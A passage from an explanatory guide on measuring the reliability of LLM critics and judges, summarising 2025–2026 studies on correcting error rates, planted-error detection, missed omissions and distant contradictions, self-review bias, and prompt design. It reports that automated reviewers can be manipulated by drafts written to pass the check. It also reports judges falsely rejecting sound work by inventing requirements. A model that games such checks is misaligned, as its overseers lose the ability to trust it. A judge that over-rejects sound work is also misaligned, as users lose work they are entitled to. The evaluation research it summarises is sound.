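The denominator s + c − 1, known as Youden's J, measures how well the critic separates violating drafts from sound ones. The shop's critic has a J of 0.85. A critic that catches 60% of violations and falsely rejects 40% of sound drafts has a J of 0.2, so dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by five. If a critic rejects violating and sound drafts at the same rate, J is zero and its rejection rate carries no information about violations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge performs better than random.

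In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two models judged answers that two older models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had given to biology questions. For Gemma 3's answers, J was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, and the corrected intervals for Gemma 3's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

The judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but when Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither interval included zero. A shop that replaces its chatbot could make the same mistake by keeping the old error rates, even if the critic and its prompt haven't changed.

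The correction also fails if the check never rejects anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering chatbot whose automatic gate ignored its critic's findings. The gate rejected none of 100 conversations, although a human review confirmed 23 defects in them. When p is zero, the top of the fraction can't be positive, so the formula gives no violations however many there are.

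A negative result means the critic rejected fewer drafts than its measured false rejection rate alone would predict. The usual practice is to report zero, with an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. The researchers estimated the model's error rates from 70 similar pairs and 94 dissimilar ones. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled data to get an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the papers under review.

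### When 30 rules each make mistakes

Suppose the shop's list grows to 30 rules, and the critic falsely rejects 1% of sound replies on each one. If the errors are independent, a sound reply passes every rule with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The critic rejects the other 26% of sound replies, about 2,550 a month. To keep the total at 5%, the critic could falsely reject only 0.17% on each rule.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If the critic misjudges a reply on one refund rule, it may well misjudge the same reply on the next. The total false rejection rate could range from 1%, if all 30 rules falsely rejected the same replies, to 30%, if no two rules falsely rejected the same reply.

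Pollanen calculates what happens between these extremes for the tests an AI model must pass before release. He assumes each candidate model has a hidden quality that affects its result on every test. With 20 tests that each wrongly fail 5% of good candidates, 36% of good candidates pass them all if the errors are independent, and 56% do if the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3. For the shop's 30 rules, the same calculation with the same correlation gives a false rejection rate of about 18% instead of 26%.

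The shop can have the critic check sound replies against the whole list of rules and count how many it rejects for any reason, without having to estimate the correlation. Multiplying the rates for single rules is useful only for planning, for example to see whether adding 20 rules is likely to make the critic reject too many sound replies.

Pollanen also considers passing a candidate that fails a few of its tests. This works when all the tests are imperfect measures of the same quality, but not when every rule is mandatory. A reply that asks for a customer's password is unacceptable even if it satisfies the other 29 rules.

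### When the label is wrong

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Some of the critic's apparent errors are actually errors in the labels, and a few wrong labels can change the result considerably.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted one false claim in the source passages for each of 300 questions. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, then judged the answers against the original passages. The judges had to flag any factual error, but the label recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted claim. A flag on an answer that avoided the planted claim therefore counted as a false alarm, even if the answer contained a different error.

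A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none as false. In 22 cases, the judge had found a real error other than the planted one. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with a lease-accounting rule that the source attributed to a different body. In two other cases the label was wrong, and the remaining case was unclear.

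The judges may still raise false alarms. By the rule of three, finding none in 25 is compatible with a rate of 12% among such cases. Only one person reviewed the cases, which were chosen to explain the disagreements, not to estimate how common each kind was. The finding does show that a correct objection can look like a false alarm when the label and the critic cover different things. For example, a test reply seeded with a refund violation might also ask for a full card number. The critic would be right to object to that request, even if the label covers only the refund rule.

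Suppose the shop rechecks the 10 false rejections in its first test and finds that three of the replies did break a rule. The false rejection rate falls from 5% to 3.6%, and the catch rate rises from 90% to 90.5%. Correcting these three labels, out of 260, nearly doubles the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the violation rate, from 2% to 3.6%.

Rechecking only the disagreements makes the critic look better than it is, because each corrected label removes one of its apparent errors. The shop should also recheck some replies on which the critic and the label agree, since both could be wrong. Selvam and Ghosh rechecked 54 such cases and confirmed all 31 apparent correct passes and 21 of the 23 apparent detections. They also rechecked nine apparent misses and confirmed six.

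#### When qualified people disagree

In the food-ordering study, two people separately labelled 80 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on 72, but one found 15 defects and the other found 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect. A second labeller is therefore useful even when the rules are clear, and discussion settles most disagreements.

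Other disagreements remain after discussion. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people familiar with gang-related activity labelled posts very differently from people who were not, and evidence that hate speech labels vary with the labeller's background. In such cases, a majority vote gives every draft a label, but the label may reflect only who happened to do the labelling.

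The shop's manager can settle most contested replies by clarifying the rule and having the replies labelled again. At Pinterest, experts usually find that the model's false detections are borderline cases under the policy. They study the recurring ones and decide whether the policy is ambiguous, a new kind of violation has appeared, or the model is wrong. If nobody can settle a case, it is better to leave it out of the two error rates and report separately how the critic treated it.

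#### Why other models can't supply the labels

Asking several models to label the test set is tempting, but they tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as this many judges:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so together they provide about as much information as 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles didn't remove the shared errors.

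Agreement between models can still help narrow down the candidates for a critic. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used it to screen judges for a dental-hygiene coaching system. On six of seven measures, two models small enough to run locally agreed with two commercial models about as well as the commercial models agreed with each other. But no dental hygienist had graded the answers, so DeShong and colleagues don't claim that any of the judges is accurate.

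### Reporting the result and repeating the test

Two recent proposals set out what to report about a judging model. Chehbouni and colleagues offer 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trials of different prompts, the final system and its evaluation. They include questions about the model's version and date of use, whether the test included hard cases, and what harm a wrong result could do. Fiedler's seven items concentrate on the statistics. They cover whether and how the figures are corrected, where the error rates come from, and what kinds of uncertainty the intervals include. Fiedler also recommends making weaker claims when J is low.

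The full set of cards suits a published study. A shop could manage with a page like this for each test:

The critic test on 1 December used 60 violating replies (25 real, 35 seeded) and 200 sound replies, all held out. Two people labelled each reply without seeing the critic's verdicts. The critic missed 6 of the 60 violating replies, or 10% (95% interval 5% to 20%), and wrongly rejected 10 of the 200 sound replies, or 5% (95% interval 3% to 9%). These figures exclude 8 contested replies, of which the critic rejected 5. No verdicts were unreadable or missing. The model version, prompt, rule list and a table of results for each rule are attached, and the chatbot version is recorded.

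The shop needs to repeat the test even if it changes nothing, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on a set of insurance cases with nested exceptions in March 2026, and the gap later closed because the model had changed. Another update could make the results worse. Dobi and colleagues fix the model version where they can and test each update on an expert-labelled set before relying on it. They also send a random sample of each day's items to human reviewers, which can reveal changes in the content as well as in the model.

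## Why critics miss violations

A critic may miss a fault because no rule covers it, because it doesn't find the evidence, or because it finds the evidence and misjudges it. These causes need different remedies, so the miss rate, which measures how many violations get through, isn't enough to decide what to change. For instance, rewording a rule won't help if the critic never connected the rule with the offending sentence.

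### Finding the cause in the log

This table gives an example of each cause, using the blender shop's list of five rules. In every case the order is 42 days old and staff have not approved a refund.

| Cause | The reply that passed | The critic's log entry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the fault | It apologises, then advises the customer to glue the cracked jug and keep using it. | All five rules "not violated", each correctly. | Write a new rule. |
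| The critic doesn't find the evidence | It is long, and its last paragraph promises a refund. | "Rule 1: not violated. The reply does not mention a refund." | Change what the critic reads or how it searches. |
| The critic misjudges the evidence | It answers a refund request with "we'll see you right". | "Rule 1: not violated. 'We'll see you right' is only reassurance." | Define the phrase, add an example or try another model. |

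A reader of the log can tell these three causes apart only if the critic returns a verdict, a quotation and a reason for every rule, because a bare "not violated" is consistent with all of them. The software should also store the complete prompt, because evidence such as the order date is sometimes missing from it.

A critic's stated reason isn't always the real one, so the shop can check the diagnosis by running the critic several more times on just the offending sentence, the rule and the facts the rule depends on. If the critic now rejects the sentence, it can judge the violation but failed to find it in the full reply. If it still passes the sentence, it is misjudging the violation, perhaps by matching words instead of applying the rule's conditions. If nobody can say which rule the reply breaks, the list is missing a rule.

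### Errors planted in research papers

Three studies from the second half of 2026 planted errors in research papers and counted how many of them AI reviewers found. The reviewers wrote referee reports without a fixed list of rules, so their detection rates don't apply directly to a critic that checks text against rules. The kinds of errors they missed are more informative than the rates.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They made three faulty copies of each paper, normally with one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error, such as a typo or a mismatch between the methods and the results. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Eleven of the twelve systems tested reviewed every copy, and the other reviewed only the astrophysics papers.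 A panel of three models decided which errors each review had found. A human who checked the panel's decisions on one paper agreed with 127 of 132.

The table compares a single GPT-5.5 call, given detailed instructions, to the group's own system, Skepthical. Skepthical combines several models with code and fetches the papers that a manuscript cites.

| Reviewer and field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
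|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| Skepthical, machine learning | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% |

Citation errors were the hardest because the evidence is often in another paper. If a manuscript misreports a figure from a cited study, a reviewer who doesn't have that study can catch the error only by already knowing the figure. The group thinks GPT-5.5 did better on machine learning partly because models are more familiar with that literature, and partly because more of the errors there were obvious to anyone who knows the field. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers, but its logs showed that it never did. Skepthical has to download them, but its citation checker still missed errors, usually because it had never selected the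 claim for checking.

The study also shows that a reviewer misses more errors when its prompt doesn't say what to look for. One prompt only asked for a referee report, while another, 471 words long, named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples. With the longer prompt, the three models tested in single calls found 8 to 16 percentage points more of the errors in astrophysics and 12 to 38 points more in machine learning. But of the flags they raised on clean astrophysics papers, the share that were clearly false also rose, from between 1% and 9% to between 17% and 27%.

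Among the general errors, reviewers found typos and similar slips more easily than some substantive errors. In the machine-learning papers, they caught 71% of the slips but only 45% of a middle group that included broken cross-references, invented evidence and conflicts between methods and results. They caught 81% of the most blatant errors, such as an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. Contradictions seem easier to find when one side is in a prominent place.

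In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found much lower detection rates with two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and left the contradicting evidence in each manuscript, so a careful reader could detect every error. The models reviewed each manuscript both as text alone and as text with figures. They found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when a one-sentence instruction to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures was added.

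These are the detection rates by type under the ordinary request:

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large, text only | Pixtral-Large, with figures | Qwen2.5-VL, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alharbi attributes the misses to the models' limited ability, since the authors' names and affiliations made no difference, but doesn't explain why the models missed some types of error more than others. A plausible reason is the distance between the pieces of text that conflict. A claim that a method "significantly outperforms" another with p = 0.08 contradicts itself within one sentence, because 0.08 is above the usual threshold for significance. A reviewer has to compare a false claim that accuracy falls with depth against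 a table elsewhere to notice the error. The models also found fewer errors overall when they had the figures, and neither could reliably check a claim against a figure.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) planted only contradictions. It put 1,164 of them into copies of 257 AI conference papers, one per copy, and sorted them by importance instead of type. A model first drew a graph of each paper that linked its main claims to the supporting claims, evidence and methods. A contradiction's "distance" was the number of links in this graph between the altered statement and the nearest main claim.

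Detection generally fell as this distance grew. The group's own system, which reads a paper in three passes before writing its review, found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. It had four attempts at each paper and needed to succeed only once. Part of its lead came from its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4. A simpler rival system improved considerably when the group gave it the same model, but it still found fewer contradictions.

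Teo and colleagues interpret distance as a measure of how much a contradiction matters. A simpler reason may also be that authors usually repeat their main claims, so an altered main claim conflicts with several other passages, while a minor experimental setting may appear only twice.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, the three-pass system found a problem similar to the stated one in only 26% of cases and identified the exact mistake in 16%. Many of these papers were in mathematics and physics, and some withdrawal notices were vague, so the comparison with planted errors is imperfect. Errors are even harder to find in drafts deliberately written to pass the check, and Teo and colleagues found that automated reviewers remain vulnerable to manipulation.

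### When the fault is something missing

A critic can't quote a missing warning the way it can quote a forbidden phrase. *AbsenceBench* (2025), an early test of whether models can detect omissions, showed them an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Even with both versions to compare, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of the time, had an F1 score of 69.6% on texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The paper suggests that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models pick out relevant text. Attention works on words that are present, so it has nothing to pick out where text was removed.

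In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness in a task that resembles a critic's work. An AI system drafts a medical note from a consultation, and a second model compares the note with the transcript. The researchers made 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered, and paired each with a correct version. They measured how often a judge rated the faulty note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Across eight prompt designs, judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

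Asking explicitly about completeness, asking eight times and having software rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable check. What helped was to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate stages that list, grade and check the facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
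| One call that lists and checks the facts, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best method still missed almost two-thirds of the omissions. In a held-out test, returning a separate verdict on each fact helped more than adding a list of facts to the prompt or using more reasoning. An ordinary judge that gave each note a single score reached 0.57 on omissions, while a checker that gave separate verdicts reached 0.79. The ordinary judge reached 0.63 with the list, 0.67 with more reasoning, and 0.70 with both.

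Averaging separate verdicts can hide a single failure. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the percentage. Flagging a note if any critical fact was missing worked much better. A critic that combines its verdicts into one compliance score would hide single violations in the same way.

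All these methods did badly when a fact was missing from one part of the note but appeared in another, such as a finding missing from the examination section but mentioned in the conclusion. The single-call method caught 4 of 57 such cases. A rule that requires information in a particular place should therefore name that place.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models review answer keys, some with a wrong item added and others with a right item removed. The models caught the added items six to seven times as often as the missing ones. The paper explains that a reviewer can check an added item by itself, but has to think of a missing item before noticing that it isn't there. Part of the gap came from how often the models raised alarms of any kind. On lists defined by a simple rule, such as words with a double letter, detection exceeded the false-alarm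 rate by 30 points for added items and 9 points for missing ones, though the true value of the 9-point difference could be zero.

The blender shop's rules about missing content should therefore say what the critic must look for. The critic can check "Tell an injured customer to stop using the product" by searching for that warning. "Answer everything the customer asked" is much harder to check. The critic should first list the questions in the customer's message, without seeing the reply, and then look for an answer to each. Code is better for checking mechanical requirements, such as whether every table is cited, since every model missed the uncited table in Ozaki's manuscript.

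### Distant contradictions and long drafts

Models can be very good at recognising a contradiction when given both sides of it. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash was over 90% accurate at deciding whether a claim conflicted with the evidence supplied. Performance varies widely between models, though, even on short inputs. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models short sets of contradictory statements about where objects were. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, pointed out the inconsistency in 99% of cases, while the older GPT-4o did so in 15%.

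To catch a contradiction in a long document, the critic first has to find the two statements that conflict. It can find a forbidden phrase by checking each statement on its own, but that isn't enough for a contradiction, which depends on a pair. A document with n statements has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 2,500 statements form about 3.1 million pairs, though a model doesn't literally compare them all.

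Some contradictions involve more than two passages. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) contains a task with 700 memos and about 2,500 statements, in which 15 memos conflict with the rest. One memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she teaches at 9 a.m. on Monday, and a third that the course's teacher is busy with it on Friday afternoon. No memo looks wrong by itself, so searching for each suspicious claim can miss the conflict. *LongHarness Bench* recommends reading everything once, recording the statements in a table or graph, and checking the combinations there.

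Length itself hurts performance, though it is hard to say how much. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested error detection in financial documents and found an average F1 score of 58% to 60% on short research reports, but only 10% to 17% on the longest types, such as bond prospectuses. The documents also differed in other ways. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) isolated length by inserting blank space between the evidence and the question. With 7,500 tokens of blank space, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, fell from 96% to 37% on a task that involved adding variables, while its score for retrieving the relevant text fell only from 100% to 92%. On school mathematics problems, both scores fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

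Larger models also lose accuracy on longer inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all 26 did worse with the longer input. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3.1, which came first at the longer length, fell from 95.5% to 90.5%. Answering these questions is probably easier than looking for faults that nobody has pointed out.

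Splitting a long draft into sections is a sensible way to check rules about single passages, but it makes contradictions harder to find because the two conflicting statements may end up in different calls. To check for contradictions, a model can extract every date, amount and commitment from the sections into one table, and code or a second call can compare the entries. The comparison can't catch a contradiction if the extraction leaves out one of the statements, so the extraction needs its own test with seeded violations.

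### Should a model check its own drafts?

A model that checks its own writing may fail to notice its mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models would correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to correct 41.4% of such errors. The average failure rate across fourteen open models was 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that rate by 89.3%, so the models evidently were able to correct these errors but weren't doing so.

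That experiment concerns a model that continues its own text. A critic normally gets the draft in a separate call, which may remove much of the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, then judge their own and one another's wrong answers in fresh calls that hid who had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others'. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. If a model accepted half of the other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.3 would mean it accepted about 70% of its own.

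When the models had to answer the question again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time, so favouritism is probably not the main reason critics miss errors. A model that misreads an image once tends to misread it again. Jin and colleagues got better results by turning the disagreement between two answers into a narrow question about the image and having a fresh call answer it without seeing either answer. The shop could similarly ask the critic whether the customer reports an injury before showing it the reply.

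There is also evidence against a general preference among models for text from their own family. The models on Zubeldia and colleagues' panel gave slightly less credit, on average, to reviews written by models from the same developer, by 1.4 points in astrophysics and 0.2 points in machine learning. However, these judges compared each review with a record of the planted errors, which left little room for preference. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, found a mixed pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three checkers, could not identify errors in the stronger models' work. All three found Claude's errors the easiest to catch.

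A critic from another model family may therefore help, but only if it is good enough. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude did hardly better in a fresh session than in the session where it had written the work, with F1 scores of 28.6% and 27.1%. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, however, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reviewed Claude's work no better than Claude did.

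Song's records of the Claude reviews are incomplete, and the study left out one set of reviews whose origin was uncertain. The study also used planted errors, which Claude would not necessarily make or overlook. Testing a critic on such errors could understate the benefit of using one from a different model family.

The shop should therefore compare possible critics on real mistakes by its own chatbot, including a fresh call to the chatbot's own model. A model from a different family is a good choice if its miss rate is at least as low, but not if it is much weaker. Models from different developers still share many errors, so checks by two of them aren't independent. If the shop can afford two calls per reply, it could reasonably try one critic from each family, though rejecting a reply whenever either critic flags it will also increase false rejections.

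## Why critics reject sound drafts

When few drafts break a rule, a critic can easily reject more sound drafts than faulty ones, so the causes of false rejections matter as much as the causes of missed violations. In hardware design, where a simulation can show whether a draft is sound, Mahmud found more than five false rejections for every missed fault.

### Twelve reviewers of hardware code

The drafts in Mahmud's RTLReviewBench are modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The rule is that a module must do what its specification says. The benchmark has 114 pairs, each with a correct module and a faulty one for the same specification. Of the faulty modules, 97 are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models, and engineers planted the faults in the other 17 by hand. A module counts as correct if it passes a simulation test and as faulty if it fails.

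The reviewing model receives the specification and one module of up to 134 lines, and it can't run the code. It returns a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason, in that order. It may also abstain. The test took place in November 2026 with 12 reviewers, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 twice because it ran with and without extended thinking.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules missed | Correct modules rejected |
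|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |

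Eleven of the twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the faults. False rejection rates varied much more, from about 2% to 59%. The reviewers made 325 false rejections and 59 misses, and 30 of those misses were Llama's. Without Llama, there were nearly ten false rejections for every miss.

The confidence scores don't help much in identifying wrong rejections, at least with the weaker reviewers. Gemma 4's output gave full confidence for 224 of the 228 modules, and its verdicts on 48 of them were wrong.

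### What the reviewers objected to

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. Some reviewers misapplied the rules of Verilog. One correct module shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in 8 bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it on the ground that the top bits would be lost, but Verilog widens the number to 8 bits before shifting it. Other reviewers invented requirements about timing, resets or coding conventions that the specification doesn't contain. Others were too strict about dialect and rejected constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog, the newer version of the language.

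Of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 false rejections, 27 involved mistakes about things like number widths and state encoding, 22 were about timing and resets, and 9 came from purism. In the other 3, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

The blender shop's critic could go wrong in the same ways. It might treat "I'll ask whether we can refund you" as a promise, although under the rule it isn't one. It might reject a polite refusal for not offering a replacement, even though no rule requires one. Or it might object to "no worries" as too informal when the shop has no rule about tone.

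All twelve reviewers rejected one supposedly correct module, with good reason. The specification requires an output of 1 for a certain input, but the module returns 0 and still passes its simulation test. Its rejection is one of only two counted as false for Claude Haiku 5.5, so the best reviewers may be better than the table suggests.

Critics also reject sound drafts when they lack context. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the reasons models gave for wrongly rejecting correct work. When the excerpts didn't show which option they described, the models cited that gap in about 60% of the wrong rejections. Labelling the excerpts eliminated this complaint. In many of the remaining rejections, the models treated "not proven" as "wrong".

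### Faults in the test itself

RTLReviewBench originally had 120 pairs. Mahmud removed six after finding that their "faulty" modules contained no logic error and had failed only because of how the simulator handles delays and start-up values. Those six pairs had produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Three of their modules, which had harmless delays, were the only reason most reviewers appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the faults from one code generator.

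For 42 of the benchmark's designs, Mahmud had both a module with a real fault and one with a fault planted by changing a single operator or value in the correct version. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones. Planted faults were probably easier to catch because each changes one visible symbol, while real faults sit in model-written code that looks right. The false rejection rate was about the same in both runs (22% and 21%), as expected, because the correct modules were identical. A test with planted violations can therefore make a critic's miss rate look too low without affecting its false rejection rate.

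Over-rejection also makes the miss rate look better than it should, since some correct rejections are made for the wrong reason. To audit the explanations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether each correct rejection named the real defect, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations the models labelled as false claims and confirmed 48 of the labels. GPT-4.1 rejected 98.2% of the faulty modules but gave the right reason for only 90.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking turned off, rejected 96.5% and gave the right reason every time.

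In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that had the wrong kind of reset, but neither mentioned the reset, and both objected instead to a construct that is legal in SystemVerilog. Each auditing model also rated explanations from its own family more favourably, by up to 9 points in Claude Sonnet's case.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that requiring a critic to justify its verdict can lead it to make many more mistakes. They took more than 700 short Python exercises from three public collections, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models, all now old, whether the code met the requirement.

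The first prompt asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and corrected code. This table gives the false rejection rates on the largest collection, which has about 500 exercises.

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
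| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o's miss rate on this collection fell from 3.7% to almost zero, avoiding 19 misses, but it rejected 267 more correct solutions. Every model rejected more correct code with the third prompt than with the first, on all three collections. Asking for an explanation alone made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but made Mistral more lenient on every collection. Adding the request for a fix then raised false rejections in every model except Llama, which was already rejecting almost everything. The request for a fix therefore looks like the more consistent cause of false rejections.

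Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14%, the model added a requirement, as Mahmud's reviewers did. Mistaken claims about boundary values made up 13%, and misreadings of the requirement 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a critic to ignore style would probably not help much.

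### Reason first or verdict first

All three of Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't improve it. Mahmud's standard prompt uses the same order, and in 15 responses the model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite one in its explanation. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct, worked through its logic, and concluded that it was faulty. When the explanation came first, all 15 verdicts were right.

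The new prompt moved the reason ahead of the verdict and required the reviewer to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. Mahmud tested the two changes separately on the three models that had improved most. Each cell below gives the false rejection rate, with the miss rate in brackets.

| Model | Verdict, then short reason | Verdict, then step-by-step reason | Short reason, then verdict | Step-by-step reason, then verdict |
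|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% (1.8%) | 61.4% (3.5%) | 33.3% (10.5%) | 19.3% (8.8%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% (2.6%) | 58.8% (3.5%) | 23.7% (13.2%) | 18.4% (14.0%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% (3.5%) | 34.2% (1.8%) | 27.2% (2.6%) | 15.8% (3.5%) |

Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the model to work step by step, with the verdict still first, lowered accuracy by about 1 point even though the answers became roughly three times as long. Making both changes raised accuracy by 13 points.

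For two of the three models, this remedy also raised the miss rate. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 45 fewer modules but missed 8 more faults, and GPT-4.1 mini's miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Some of the newly missed faults may be in modules that these models had previously rejected for the wrong reason. Gemma 4 improved without missing more faults. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not in the four-way comparison, made fewer false rejections with the new prompt, but its miss rate rose from 26% to 36%. Models that already reason at length before answering changed little.

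Jin and Chen's models gave their explanations after the verdict, so the explanations can't have changed it. The request itself must have made the models stricter. Jin and Chen suggest that a more demanding prompt may imply a more demanding standard. Their longest prompt asks for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no, which could lead a model to expect a fault, much like the critique instruction in Constitutional AI. But that doesn't explain why a request for an explanation made Mistral more lenient. Neither study tested the effect of order directly by running the same prompts with the explanation before the verdict. Mahmud also had no version that asked for a verdict alone.

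Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested LLM judges with and without a written explanation before the decision. Most were less consistent without the explanation, but on harder comparisons some of the strongest were as consistent or more so.

Zhang and colleagues tested small models that judge medical and scientific answers, and got the opposite result from Mahmud. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Putting the critique first made the judges stricter, so they rejected some criteria that were actually met. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. The kind of text may matter too, since writing a critique tends to involve looking for faults, while tracing a circuit step by step need not. Putting the reasoning first is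 a sensible starting point for a critic that doesn't already reason before it answers, but both orders are worth testing on the same labelled drafts.

### Longer prompts, stricter critics

A prompt can also make a critic stricter for reasons unrelated to the order of the answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs by combining ten reasoning models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design judged 600 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were given the correct answer to compare against, so their task was easier than that of most critics.

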